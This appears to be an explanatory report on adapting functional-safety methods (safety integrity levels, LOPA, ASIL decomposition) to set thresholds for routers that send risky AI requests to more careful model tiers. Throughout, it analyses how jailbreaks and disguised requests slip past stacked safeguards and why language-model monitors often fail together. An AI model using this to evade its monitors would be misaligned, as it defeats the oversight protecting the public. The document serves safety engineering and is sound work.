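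Most of the requests are in English, and most of the HELM conversations are a single message long. A router that reads an entire conversation might do better than this one, or it might encounter more unfamiliar situations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dominate the AgentDojo results, are old models. Newer models may all resist these attacks well enough that routing would help even less, or their weaknesses may differ in ways a router could use.

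The largest gap in the evidence concerns fallback, because HELM's labels record whether an answer was harmful but not how much it would help someone cause harm. A vague, mistaken account of how to make a nerve agent and a correct one can count as the same failure. A test with such labels can't measure whether fallback made the help less useful to an attacker. The weak results for routing in the HELM data therefore apply mainly to escalation. To test fallback, researchers would have to compare how far people get with a dangerous task using a router and using each model alone.

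## How do safety engineers decide how reliable each part must be?

The tests so far compare the harm done by a router and by single models, but they don't show how reliable a safeguard has to be. Engineers who design chemical plants, cars and aircraft have worked on that question for decades, and an operator might hope to borrow their methods.

Safety engineers make these decisions in a field called functional safety, which deals with equipment that has to act correctly at the right moment, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A thicker tank wall also makes a plant safer, but it falls outside the field because it doesn't have to act.

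### From a tolerable accident to a reliability target

Suppose a tank's pressure control fails about once in ten years, and the tank would then burst unless something stopped it. The company decides that it could tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve may therefore fail on at most one in 500 of the occasions when the plant needs it. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, which reprints an explanation from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives the general formula:

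PFD = h / d

PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the tolerable number of accidents per year, and d is the number of times per year the safeguard has to act. Here, PFD = h / d = 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sorts these targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The table gives the levels for safety functions needed no more than about once a year. The typical uses come from *IEC 61508:2010*, an online summary of the standard.

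| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Simple interlocks and shutdowns |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Most safety functions in process plants |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Process plants where an accident would be very serious |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Protection of nuclear reactors |

The valve needs SIL 2. No one may claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for a single electronic system, because the IEC considers this the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve. A company that needs more protection than that must add a different kind of safeguard or make the process less dangerous.

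For functions that work often or continuously, such as a car's steering, IEC counts dangerous failures per hour instead. When a function is always in use, any failure can lead straight to an accident, so the number of demands no longer matters.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function. Suppose a pressure sensor fails on 0.4% of demands, the computer that reads it on 0.05%, and the valve on 0.7%. Each rate is low enough for SIL 2, but together the parts fail on about 1.15% of demands, so the function only reaches SIL 1.

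The level also depends on how often engineers test the equipment. A valve that has stuck open looks normal until it has to close. If the valve sticks about once in 100 years and engineers test it every year, it stays stuck for an average of half a year before they find out, which gives a PFD of about 0.5%. With a test every three years, the PFD is 1.5%, and the valve drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

### Who decides what is tolerable?

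IEC 61508 does not assign a level to any particular function. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, the choice has to come from detailed knowledge of the application. (The current edition dates from 2010. IEC (2026) closed the vote on the new one on November 13 but has not yet published it.)

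The draft's part on methods, IEC (2025), lists what a company should consider when it sets a tolerable risk, including the law, regulators' guidance, independent expert advice and discussions with the parties involved. IEC also considers the views of the people exposed to the danger important. The target is normally stricter for risks to the public than for risks to employees.

A risk target for one worker has to cover everything that might kill them at work, because small risks add up, as they do across an AI service's requests. IEC's simplest method is to give each safety function a fixed percentage of the total. If a worker's total risk of death should stay below 1 in 10,000 per year and the site has 20 separate hazards, each might get 5%, or 1 in 200,000 per year.

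Accidents that could kill many people at once usually have a separate limit on how often they may happen, which falls as the number of deaths rises. A company might accept an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 only once in a million years. A company that is especially averse to disasters would make the limit fall faster.

### Risk graphs

A risk graph is a decision tree for choosing an integrity level without an explicit calculation. The team answers four questions about a hazard: how bad the consequences would be, how much of the time people are exposed to it, whether they could avoid the harm once something went wrong, and how often the safeguard would be needed.

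For example, an industrial oven's flame might go out every few years, and the oven can explode if gas keeps flowing. An explosion would probably kill anyone nearby. An operator is there for less than a tenth of the working day but would have no warning. In a typical risk graph, this limited exposure would lower the required level by one, say from SIL 3 to SIL 2. If a loud hiss reliably gave the operator time to leave, the level might fall again.

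The method is quick enough for a team to use on the hundreds of safety functions in a large plant. But the result depends on where the graph's designer drew the lines between "rare" and "frequent" exposure and between a "serious" and a "very serious" accident.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, uses numbers instead of categories. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, date its general use to a textbook published in 2001. An engineer estimates how often something happens that could cause the accident, then multiplies that by each protection layer's chance of failing. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident whether or not the others work. In an example from *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023), an event would happen 2.5 times a year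 without protection. One layer fails 1 time in 10 and another fails 1 time in 100, which leaves 0.0025 events a year.

In a more realistic case, a vessel of flammable liquid can overflow for two reasons. Its control system fails about once in ten years. An operator also fills the vessel by hand twice a year and makes a serious mistake in one fill in ten, or 0.2 mistakes a year. The vessel has an alarm on separate equipment and an overflow pipe that leads to a safe drain. The failure rates in the table are illustrative.

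| | Control system fails | Operator makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Times per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the alarm doesn't lead to action in time | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the overflow pipe fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a spill ignites and kills someone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

The total is 0.00021 fatal accidents a year. If the company allows no more than one in a million years, it needs another safeguard that fails on no more than 1 in 210 demands, such as an automatic shut-off rated SIL 2.

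The alarm gets no credit in the second column because the person who should respond to it has just made the mistake. This rule comes from *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance written after a fuel tank at Britain's Buncefield depot overflowed in 2005 and the vapor exploded. If the engineer had counted the alarm in both columns, the total would have been 0.00003, and a shut-off at SIL 1 would have seemed sufficient.

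The rule is deliberately cautious, since people sometimes notice their own mistakes. A company can claim credit for this under the guidance if a specialist in human error supports the claim with a detailed analysis. According to the guidance, checks by a second person often reduce risk less than expected, partly because operators may be reluctant to check each other.

The same reasoning applies to computers. If a control system's failure could start the accident, an alarm that runs on the same system may fail along with it. The guidance allows some credit for the alarm if the two are sufficiently independent, for instance with separate sensors and valves, but some companies refuse to count two functions separately if they share a processor. Under IEC 61508, a company can't claim that a control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it built the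 system to the standard.

An engineer also has to decide whether to add up the likelihoods of an accident's different causes. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) contrasts analyses that consider one cause with those that consider several. In the vessel example, adding them up makes little difference because operator error accounts for 95% of the total. But if ten equally likely causes could each lead to the same explosion, a safeguard made only reliable enough for one of them would allow ten times as many accidents as intended.

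### How car makers grade a hazard

Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262. Its automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, run from A to D, with D the strictest. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that three ratings determine the level. Severity ranges from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, rated E0 to E4, reflects how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, rated C0 to C3, reflects how easily the driver, not the car's electronics, could prevent harm.

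A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management, written QM.

Suppose the motor that assists a car's steering could turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed. The crash could be fatal (S3), people drive on motorways often (E4), and few drivers could hold the car in its lane (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the requirement that the steering not move by itself gets ASIL D.

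If the manufacturer fitted a motor so weak that almost any driver could overpower it, controllability would improve to C1 and the requirement would fall to ASIL B. A program that limits a strong motor would not justify the same reduction, because the program might itself fail, so the engineers have to rate the hazard as if such electronic protection didn't exist.

ISO 26262 has no equivalent of the demand rate in LOPA. Its rating takes into account how often the driving situation occurs but not how likely the fault is, because the rating is used to decide how hard engineers must work to make the fault unlikely.

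### Dividing one requirement between two parts

Developing a complicated steering computer to ASIL D is expensive. Under a rule called decomposition, the manufacturer can instead give the requirement to two independent parts, each with a lower grade. These could be the main computer and a simple monitor that cuts power to the steering motor if it moves without a command. Each part must be able to prevent the dangerous movement by itself.

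According to *ASIL Decomposition*, a set of engineering notes, the most common ways to divide ASIL D are into B and B or into C and A. If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts of any permitted combination add up to the original. Engineers write the original grade in parentheses after the new one, as in B(D), so that nobody forgets the original requirement.

The lower grades relax the rules for how engineers develop the two parts, but the complete system must still meet the ASIL D limit on random hardware failures. If the parts are not sufficiently independent, both keep the original grade, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

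Independence matters because one cause can make several safeguards fail together, which is called common-cause failure. Suppose each of two parts fails on 1 in 100 demands. If the failures were independent, both parts would fail together on 1 in 10,000 demands. But if 5% of each part's failures came from a shared cause, such as a loss of power, both would fail together on 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² of demands, or about 1 in 1,700.

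Better parts don't solve this problem. If each part failed on only 1 in 1,000 demands and 5% of those failures still had a shared cause, both parts would fail together on about 1 in 20,000 demands, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. An engineer would do better to look for the shared cause, so ISO 26262 requires a dependent failure analysis. This analysis checks whether a single event could defeat the separation between the parts, according to exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*.

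Parts with different grades that run on the same computer must meet a different condition, called freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one part must not spread to another. For example, a fault in a QM music player must not overwrite the memory that an ASIL D braking program uses. Embitel's *How Important is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* points out that this condition doesn't rule out failures with a common cause. A power cut, for instance, could stop both programs. Decomposition requires protection from both spreading failures and common causes.

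The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, distinguishes two ways to design such software. In a "mixed ASIL" design, each program keeps its own grade, and the manufacturer has to show that lower-graded programs can't interfere with higher-graded ones, for instance because they can't access each other's memory. In a "maximum ASIL" design, the manufacturer develops everything on the computer to the highest grade any part needs. It then doesn't have to show that the programs can't interfere, but it could have to develop a music player to the same grade as brake software.

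### Aviation's version

Aircraft makers assign development assurance levels, from E to A (the strictest), starting with how a failure would affect the whole aircraft. A failure that could cause a crash with many deaths must be "extremely improbable", usually taken to mean less than once per billion flight hours, and the function that prevents it starts at level A.

*Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754A) covers how to assign levels with and without credit for the system's architecture. If the aircraft would be in danger only if two independent functions both failed, the manufacturer may develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. This resembles decomposition in cars, but ARP4754A lets two equal parts drop only one grade from the top, while ISO 26262 lets them drop two. The grades aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't prove that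 the aviation rule is stricter.

ARP4754A also distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that two functions have different requirements, such as measuring speed by air pressure and by satellite. Item development independence means that the computers or programs were developed separately. If two teams write different programs from the same mistaken requirement, the programs have only item development independence, and both will make the same mistake.

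The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells aircraft makers in *AC 20-174* (2011) to propose and justify their levels in a certification plan and to coordinate with the agency early. Most active civil programs still use ARP4754A rather than the later ARP4754B, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*.

### Why the level also governs how people write software

A valve fails because it corrodes or wears out, and engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often that will happen. Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer has written "less than" where the design needed "greater than", the program will be wrong every time it meets that condition and right otherwise. Running a second copy doesn't help, because it contains the same error.

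IEC calls these systematic failures and says their probability "cannot in general be quantified". So for software, the level sets how carefully people must work. According to Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change with respect to the*, a higher SIL requires more rigorous development. In aviation, level C software needs tests that run every statement at least once. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "deploy the brakes if the wheels are down and the aircraft is on the ground", testers would have to change each condition separately and check that the result changed.

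Testing alone could not establish the strictest targets because, as with Fable 5.1's classifiers, even a perfect test score does not rule out a small failure rate. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a company would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

IEC's solution is to let a company claim it has met the numerical target if it has followed every requirement for that level. This is the weakest step in the method. Careful development almost certainly reduces errors, but nobody has measured whether SIL 3 practices produce software that fails one-tenth as often as software produced with SIL 2 practices. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the level a function needs and the "systematic capability" the development process has achieved.

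A related argument arose in aviation when EASA, the European regulator, consulted on new rules. Airbus objected to treating development assurance levels as safety objectives in themselves. EASA replied that for development errors, a goal such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. EASA's position is more modest than IEC's because it doesn't turn good practice into a failure rate.

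### What critics say

The best-known criticism concerns risk matrices, grids that combine a likelihood rating with a severity rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. He also showed that when rarer hazards tend to be more severe, a matrix can rank hazards less accurately than chance.

One cause is that people treat ranks as quantities. Suppose a company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, but each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. But the first hazard is ten times less likely and 100 times more severe, so it does ten times as much expected harm despite its lower score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates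 it with an example from Cox that compares environmental hazards, including a fuel leak.

Adding the ratings would give the right order here, since adding steps on a tenfold scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The ASIL table therefore avoids this mistake if each step in severity, exposure and controllability represents a similar change in risk. That is only roughly true, because a fatal injury is not ten times as bad as a severe one in any obvious sense.

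Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that risk matrices can mislead inexperienced or biased users, but still finds them effective for keeping a workshop on track and drawing attention to the highest priorities. Those benefits are reasonable grounds for using a matrix to start a discussion, but not for using one to decide how much to spend on a safeguard.

Experts can also disagree about the ratings. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, notes that rating controllability means defining what an average driver can do, and that published examples of ratings aren't binding. If two teams differed by one class on each of the three ratings, one could assign ASIL D and the other ASIL A to the same fault. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015) offers a common method with worked results, which should narrow these differences, but it covers only collision hazards in passenger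 cars of up to 3.5 metric tons.

LOPA can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In the vessel example, the engineer multiplied one frequency by three probabilities. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81, or nearly two integrity levels. The errors would usually partly cancel, but "1 in 210" is still far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. The Buncefield guidance lists such problems in LOPA studies, including uncertain chances of ignition, reliability data that the site's own experience didn't justify, and no allowance for common-cause failure.

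Practitioners answer some of these criticisms by calibrating their risk graphs. They tie each category to a range of numbers and check the results against the company's tolerable risk. Suppose one branch of a graph covers accidents that would kill 0.1 to 1 people on average, in places that are occupied 10% to 100% of the time, where escape is impossible and the safeguard has to act 0.1 to 1 times a year. The company tolerates one death in 10,000 years. If every value is at the top of its range, there would be one death a year without the safeguard, so the branch must require a safeguard that fails no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, which is the strict end of SIL 3.

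Most hazards on that branch will be less dangerous. One with 0.3 expected deaths, 30% occupancy and 0.3 demands a year would cause 0.027 deaths a year, and would need only a SIL 2 safeguard that failed on 1 in 270 demands. IEC calls this way of setting the boundaries very conservative, because few real cases are at the worst end of every range.

The caution costs money, and it can create danger if a more elaborate safeguard shuts the plant down unnecessarily, because restarting has its own hazards. A company can limit the cost by using the graph to sort its safety functions and then applying LOPA to those rated SIL 2 or above. Calibration also can't correct a team's wrong choice of branch. If the team wrongly believes that workers could escape, the graph will give too low a level, however carefully it was calibrated.

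## Can those engineering methods set the thresholds for routing between models?

A plant engineer starts with the number of accidents a company can tolerate and works back to how often each safeguard may fail. The operator of a routed AI service could do the same calculation to find how many dangerous requests its router may miss, then set the router's threshold to match. The table shows how the parts of the two calculations correspond.

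| In a chemical plant | In a routed AI service |
|---|---|
| Hazard, such as a burst tank | Task class, such as requests for a working attack program |
| Demand on a safeguard | One serious attempt to get dangerous help |
| Integrity level | Tier |
| Protection layers, such as an alarm and a shut-off valve | The router, the model's own refusals, and a monitor that checks its output |
| Tolerable accidents per year | Tolerable harmful successes per year |

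The first steps carry over easily. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that engineers treat a control system as a black box when they work out its integrity level, so it doesn't matter whether the system contains AI. If help with a dangerous virus would be catastrophic, that class of task needs the strictest level, whatever kind of program guards it.

The engineering concepts correspond less closely to tiers and routers. An integrity level is a requirement, while a tier is a model with its safeguards, so the operator still has to check that the tier meets the level its tasks need. An ordinary protection layer can also fail without affecting the others, as when a shut-off valve still works after the alarm breaks. But when a router misses a dangerous request, it also changes which model answers, and that model may have the weakest refusals.

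### The router's own integrity level

In a service that escalates risky requests, the overall failure rate on serious attempts is

(1 − m) × c + m × w

where m is the router's miss rate, c is the careful tier's failure rate and w is the lowest tier's. Suppose the careful tier gives harmful help on 1 serious attempt in 10,000 and the lowest tier on 1 in 10. With a router that misses 1%, the service fails on about 11 attempts in 10,000, and 10 of those 11 failures come from the misses. Improving the careful tier would achieve almost nothing. For the service to fail no more than twice as often as its careful tier, the router could miss only about 1 attempt in 1,000.

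A router that separates high-risk from low-risk work therefore has to meet the reliability standard for the most serious task it handles, however rare that task is. For example, a router that sorts a million recipe requests and ten requests for help with a virus has to be reliable enough for the virus requests.

The operator can relax this standard by counting the lowest tier's refusals as a separate layer, much as car makers divide one requirement between two parts. The limit of 1 in 1,000 already includes this allowance, because it assumes that the lowest tier stops nine out of ten missed requests. But a request worded innocently enough to get past the router may also get past the model. If the lowest tier failed to stop half of the missed requests, the limit would tighten to 1 in 5,000.

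Car makers don't have to separate programs of different grades if they develop every program that runs on the same computer to the highest grade. Similarly, sending every request to the careful tier costs more but removes the need for a router, which could fail.

### A worked allocation

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get one kind of dangerous help. The router, the model's refusals and the output monitor each fail on 10% of them. If the failures are independent, 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 attempt succeeds each year. An operator that can tolerate only one success in ten years needs safeguards that together fail on at most 1 attempt in 10,000. These fail on 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too often.

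The operator could close the gap by cutting the router's miss rate to 1%, using conformal calibration to choose the new threshold.

The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms. If the false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 5%, a service with a million harmless requests a year would give degraded answers to 50,000 of them instead of 1,000, and would prevent 0.9 harmful successes.

If 10% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a disguise that fools all three layers at once, those shared failures alone let through 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 attempts a year. The remaining failures let through about 0.7, for a total of about 10.7. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 10.1. Even with five layers, the total would stay below 0.1 only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of each layer's failures had a shared cause.

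The names of the integrity levels can mislead an operator. A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the level for protecting nuclear reactors. But that scale is for safeguards needed about once a year or less. A safeguard needed 1,000 times a year belongs on the hourly scale. At that rate, the same limit allows one harmful success in ten years, or about 1 in 88,000 hours. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which compares the scales of several industries, puts SIL 1, the weakest level, at about 1 in 100,000 hours. The same target is therefore nearly as strict as reactor protection on one scale and too lax for any level on the other. Both descriptions are fair, because the safeguard must be very reliable on each attempt, yet one serious accident every ten years would be a terrible record for a chemical plant. An operator would do better to state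 both rates and leave out the label.

### Do safeguards around language models fail together?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The value of a layer of defense depends almost entirely on how much its failures overlap with those of the other layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme cases. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in 10 if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many ways of failing were common to several of them.

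*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap for safeguards that check an agent's actions. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which the safeguards should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates separately | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
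|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. If half of each layer's failures in the allocation example came from a cause shared by all three layers, about 50 attempts would succeed each year instead of 1.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical single miss rate. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the rules combined with a judge to about 2. Four judges were equivalent to only about 1.65, counting an action as missed if a judge referred it to a human. Pairing judges from different companies did little better than pairing judges from the same one.

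Other research suggests that this overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may persist as models improve. The study used exam questions, not attacks, but *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often defeat other models' safeguards too.

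Part of the overlap arises because some cases are hard for every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a stack of seven safeguards and found that the difficulty of the harmful tasks explained much of the overlap. They couldn't show that any particular pair shared a weakness beyond task difficulty, but estimates based on testing each layer separately still understated what got through the complete stack. An operator's total is the same whether two safeguards share a flaw or the same cases are hard for both, but the cause affects which remedy will work. Buying a judge from another company won't help with a case that is hard for every safeguard.

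Yang's rules overlapped little with the judges, probably because they work in a completely different way, although the sample was too small to prove independence. The rules were much less capable outside the subjects they covered, and missed 53% on a set of actions involving cloud services and databases. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's overall miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company that measured only the rule layer would have recorded an improvement, even though the combined safeguards were no better.

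The router, the model's refusals and the output monitor in the allocation example usually all depend on language models or classifiers that read the same words, so they probably resemble Yang's pairs of judges more than the pairing of rules with a judge. A safeguard that uses other information should overlap with them less. For instance, clever wording in a request doesn't make a check on the user's identity less reliable.

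### How many tests would be enough?

If a safeguard fails on a share p of attempts, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, an operator needs enough failure-free trials to make this chance at most 5% when p equals the limit. The number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the limit, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and 1 in 10,000, the target in the allocation example, takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the 1 in 10,000 target takes about 47,000 trials. At 1,000 real attempts a year, collecting 30,000 would take 30 years.

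Testing the three layers separately takes fewer trials than testing the complete system, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, and Yang's results for pairs of judges suggest that this assumption is wrong. Showing that one layer fails less than 10% of the time takes 29 trials without a failure, so testing all three takes 87. If the layers did fail independently, multiplying the three limits would put the system's failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing the same limit by testing the complete system takes 3,000 trials.

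Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the trials in such a count must also represent actual use, be independent of each other, have an accurate judge, and all test the same version of the system. All four conditions are hard to meet with language models.

Which trials are representative depends on who uses the service. Two companies could run the same router at the same threshold and get different failure rates because their customers ask different things. Attackers create a more serious problem because they can study the router and write requests to make it fail. Thirty thousand ordinary trials reveal little about such requests. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites tests in which leading models failed to detect 12% of requests outside their intended subjects, and 71% after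 someone altered the requests to deceive them.

Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. For accidents, the number of flaws that testers find is therefore a poor guide to safety. But rarity doesn't protect against attackers, because someone who knows how to trigger a "5,000-year" flaw can trigger it every day.

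Trials also overlap when testers reword the same tasks. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 tasks, each worded 30 ways, and the wording makes no difference, the results support only a failure rate below about 3%, not 0.1%.

The judge needs a definition of failure before it can count failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language models have no specification to measure them against, so researchers often define failure informally. An AI judge may also share the tested model's mistakes. Kim, Garg and their coauthors found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same error. If a judge notices only half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a maximum failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in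 1,000.

Updates are a problem because the evidence applies only to the version the operator tested. In Yang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions in one run and 38 in another, while the newer Sonnet 5 missed 95. An operator that upgraded its monitor without retesting could have missed several times as many dangerous actions as it expected.

Operators may not know which model version they are using. Yang requested Opus 5 for one judge, but Opus 4.8 handled 50 of its 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign was a field in the technical log. Anthropic reroutes hacking requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, which might explain the switches, though Yang draws no conclusion about their cause. If it does, Anthropic's routing was changing a safeguard in another company's service.

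Software can run 30,000 trials overnight, and Zhao describes how testers can reduce the number of trials by running dangerous cases more often than they occur, then adjusting the results to match real use. But testers still have to know how common each kind of case is, which they can't know for attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Integrity levels for AI

According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508's guidance on software recommends against using AI at SIL 2 or above because AI can make a design harder to understand, predict and test. Railway requirements are especially strict. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a SIL 4 function may fail only about once in 100,000 years, and that railways don't currently use AI for critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

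For software, the levels set development practices instead of measured failure rates, so a company can't get around this by measuring an AI system's failure rate and reading off its level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a list of such practices for AI would have to be as effective as the existing lists are for conventional software, and expresses doubt that anyone could support such a claim in practice.

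*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) offers a partial answer. It combines the usual integrity level with a rating of how complex the AI's task is, based on how varied its inputs are and how unpredictable its outputs are, to determine how demanding development and testing should be. Under this approach, a router that chooses between two tiers would be easier to justify than a chatbot that can write anything, but it would still be hard to justify because people can type anything into the router. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach et al., 2024) gives developers a model for estimating which level an AI-based safety system could reach.

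International standards bodies have begun to fill the gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to develop safety functions. A router's classifier would be AI inside a safety function, while Yang's fixed rules would be a conventional safeguard around an AI agent. As a technical report, it describes methods but doesn't set requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published later in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles.

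TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, will go further. Its first part contains requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part describes guidance with much the same scope as TR 5469. The third part gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of it on April 11, 2026. ISO/IEC also plans for the series to consider how security threats can affect safety, which matters for routers because the failure rates in older standards are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause the failure.

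### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, looks like a risk graph but does a different job. It grades a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, after someone has found it. Anthropic scores each one on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for?
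- Ease of weaponization: how little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker learn it?

The sum of the scores puts the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding the scores, as car makers add severity, exposure and controllability, depends on the doubtful assumption that every step matters about equally. If the other scores have a maximum of 4, as capability gain does, a secret technique that gives expert-level help might score 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10, and a widely known trick that helps only slightly might score 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 11. The trick would rank higher, although the secret technique could do far more damage if a hostile government already had it. Anthropic's rules partly correct for this by letting reviewers raise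 the final level above the calculated one, but never lower it.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores, so the grade depends heavily on who decides what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 led to export controls, yet under this rule it would presumably score zero too if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work.

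CJS measures how serious a safeguard's failure is after it has happened, so it can help a company decide what to repair first. It can't determine how many requests a router may miss, because it doesn't produce a required reliability. A risk graph does, starting from the hazard before any safeguard is in place.

Layer of protection analysis could still improve the calculation, because it adds up the different causes of an accident and a severe jailbreak can be treated as one of them. Suppose that once in 20 years someone publishes a technique that defeats every layer, and 200 attempts succeed before the company stops it. That adds an average of 10 harmful successes a year, 100 times the target of 0.1. Stopping the technique in half the time would prevent about 5 of those a year. If the technique made every dangerous request look harmless, no change to the router's threshold would prevent any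 of them.

### Discipline or false precision?

The argument for these methods is that they force an operator to write down its assumptions, which others can then dispute. A company can describe its router, model and monitor as three layers of defense without giving any figures, but to claim 0.1 harmful successes a year it has to state how many attempts it expects and how much its safeguards overlap. Some conclusions also hold even when those figures are badly wrong. In the allocation example, shared causes raise the total almost elevenfold whether people make 100 attempts a year or 100,000.

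Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest standards similar to integrity levels for the most advanced AI, despite long-standing reservations about such levels. They also criticize AI developers for relying too much on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not only because they pass their tests. Even if nobody could attach a failure rate to an integrity level, a company could use it to decide which routers should get the most careful design and review.

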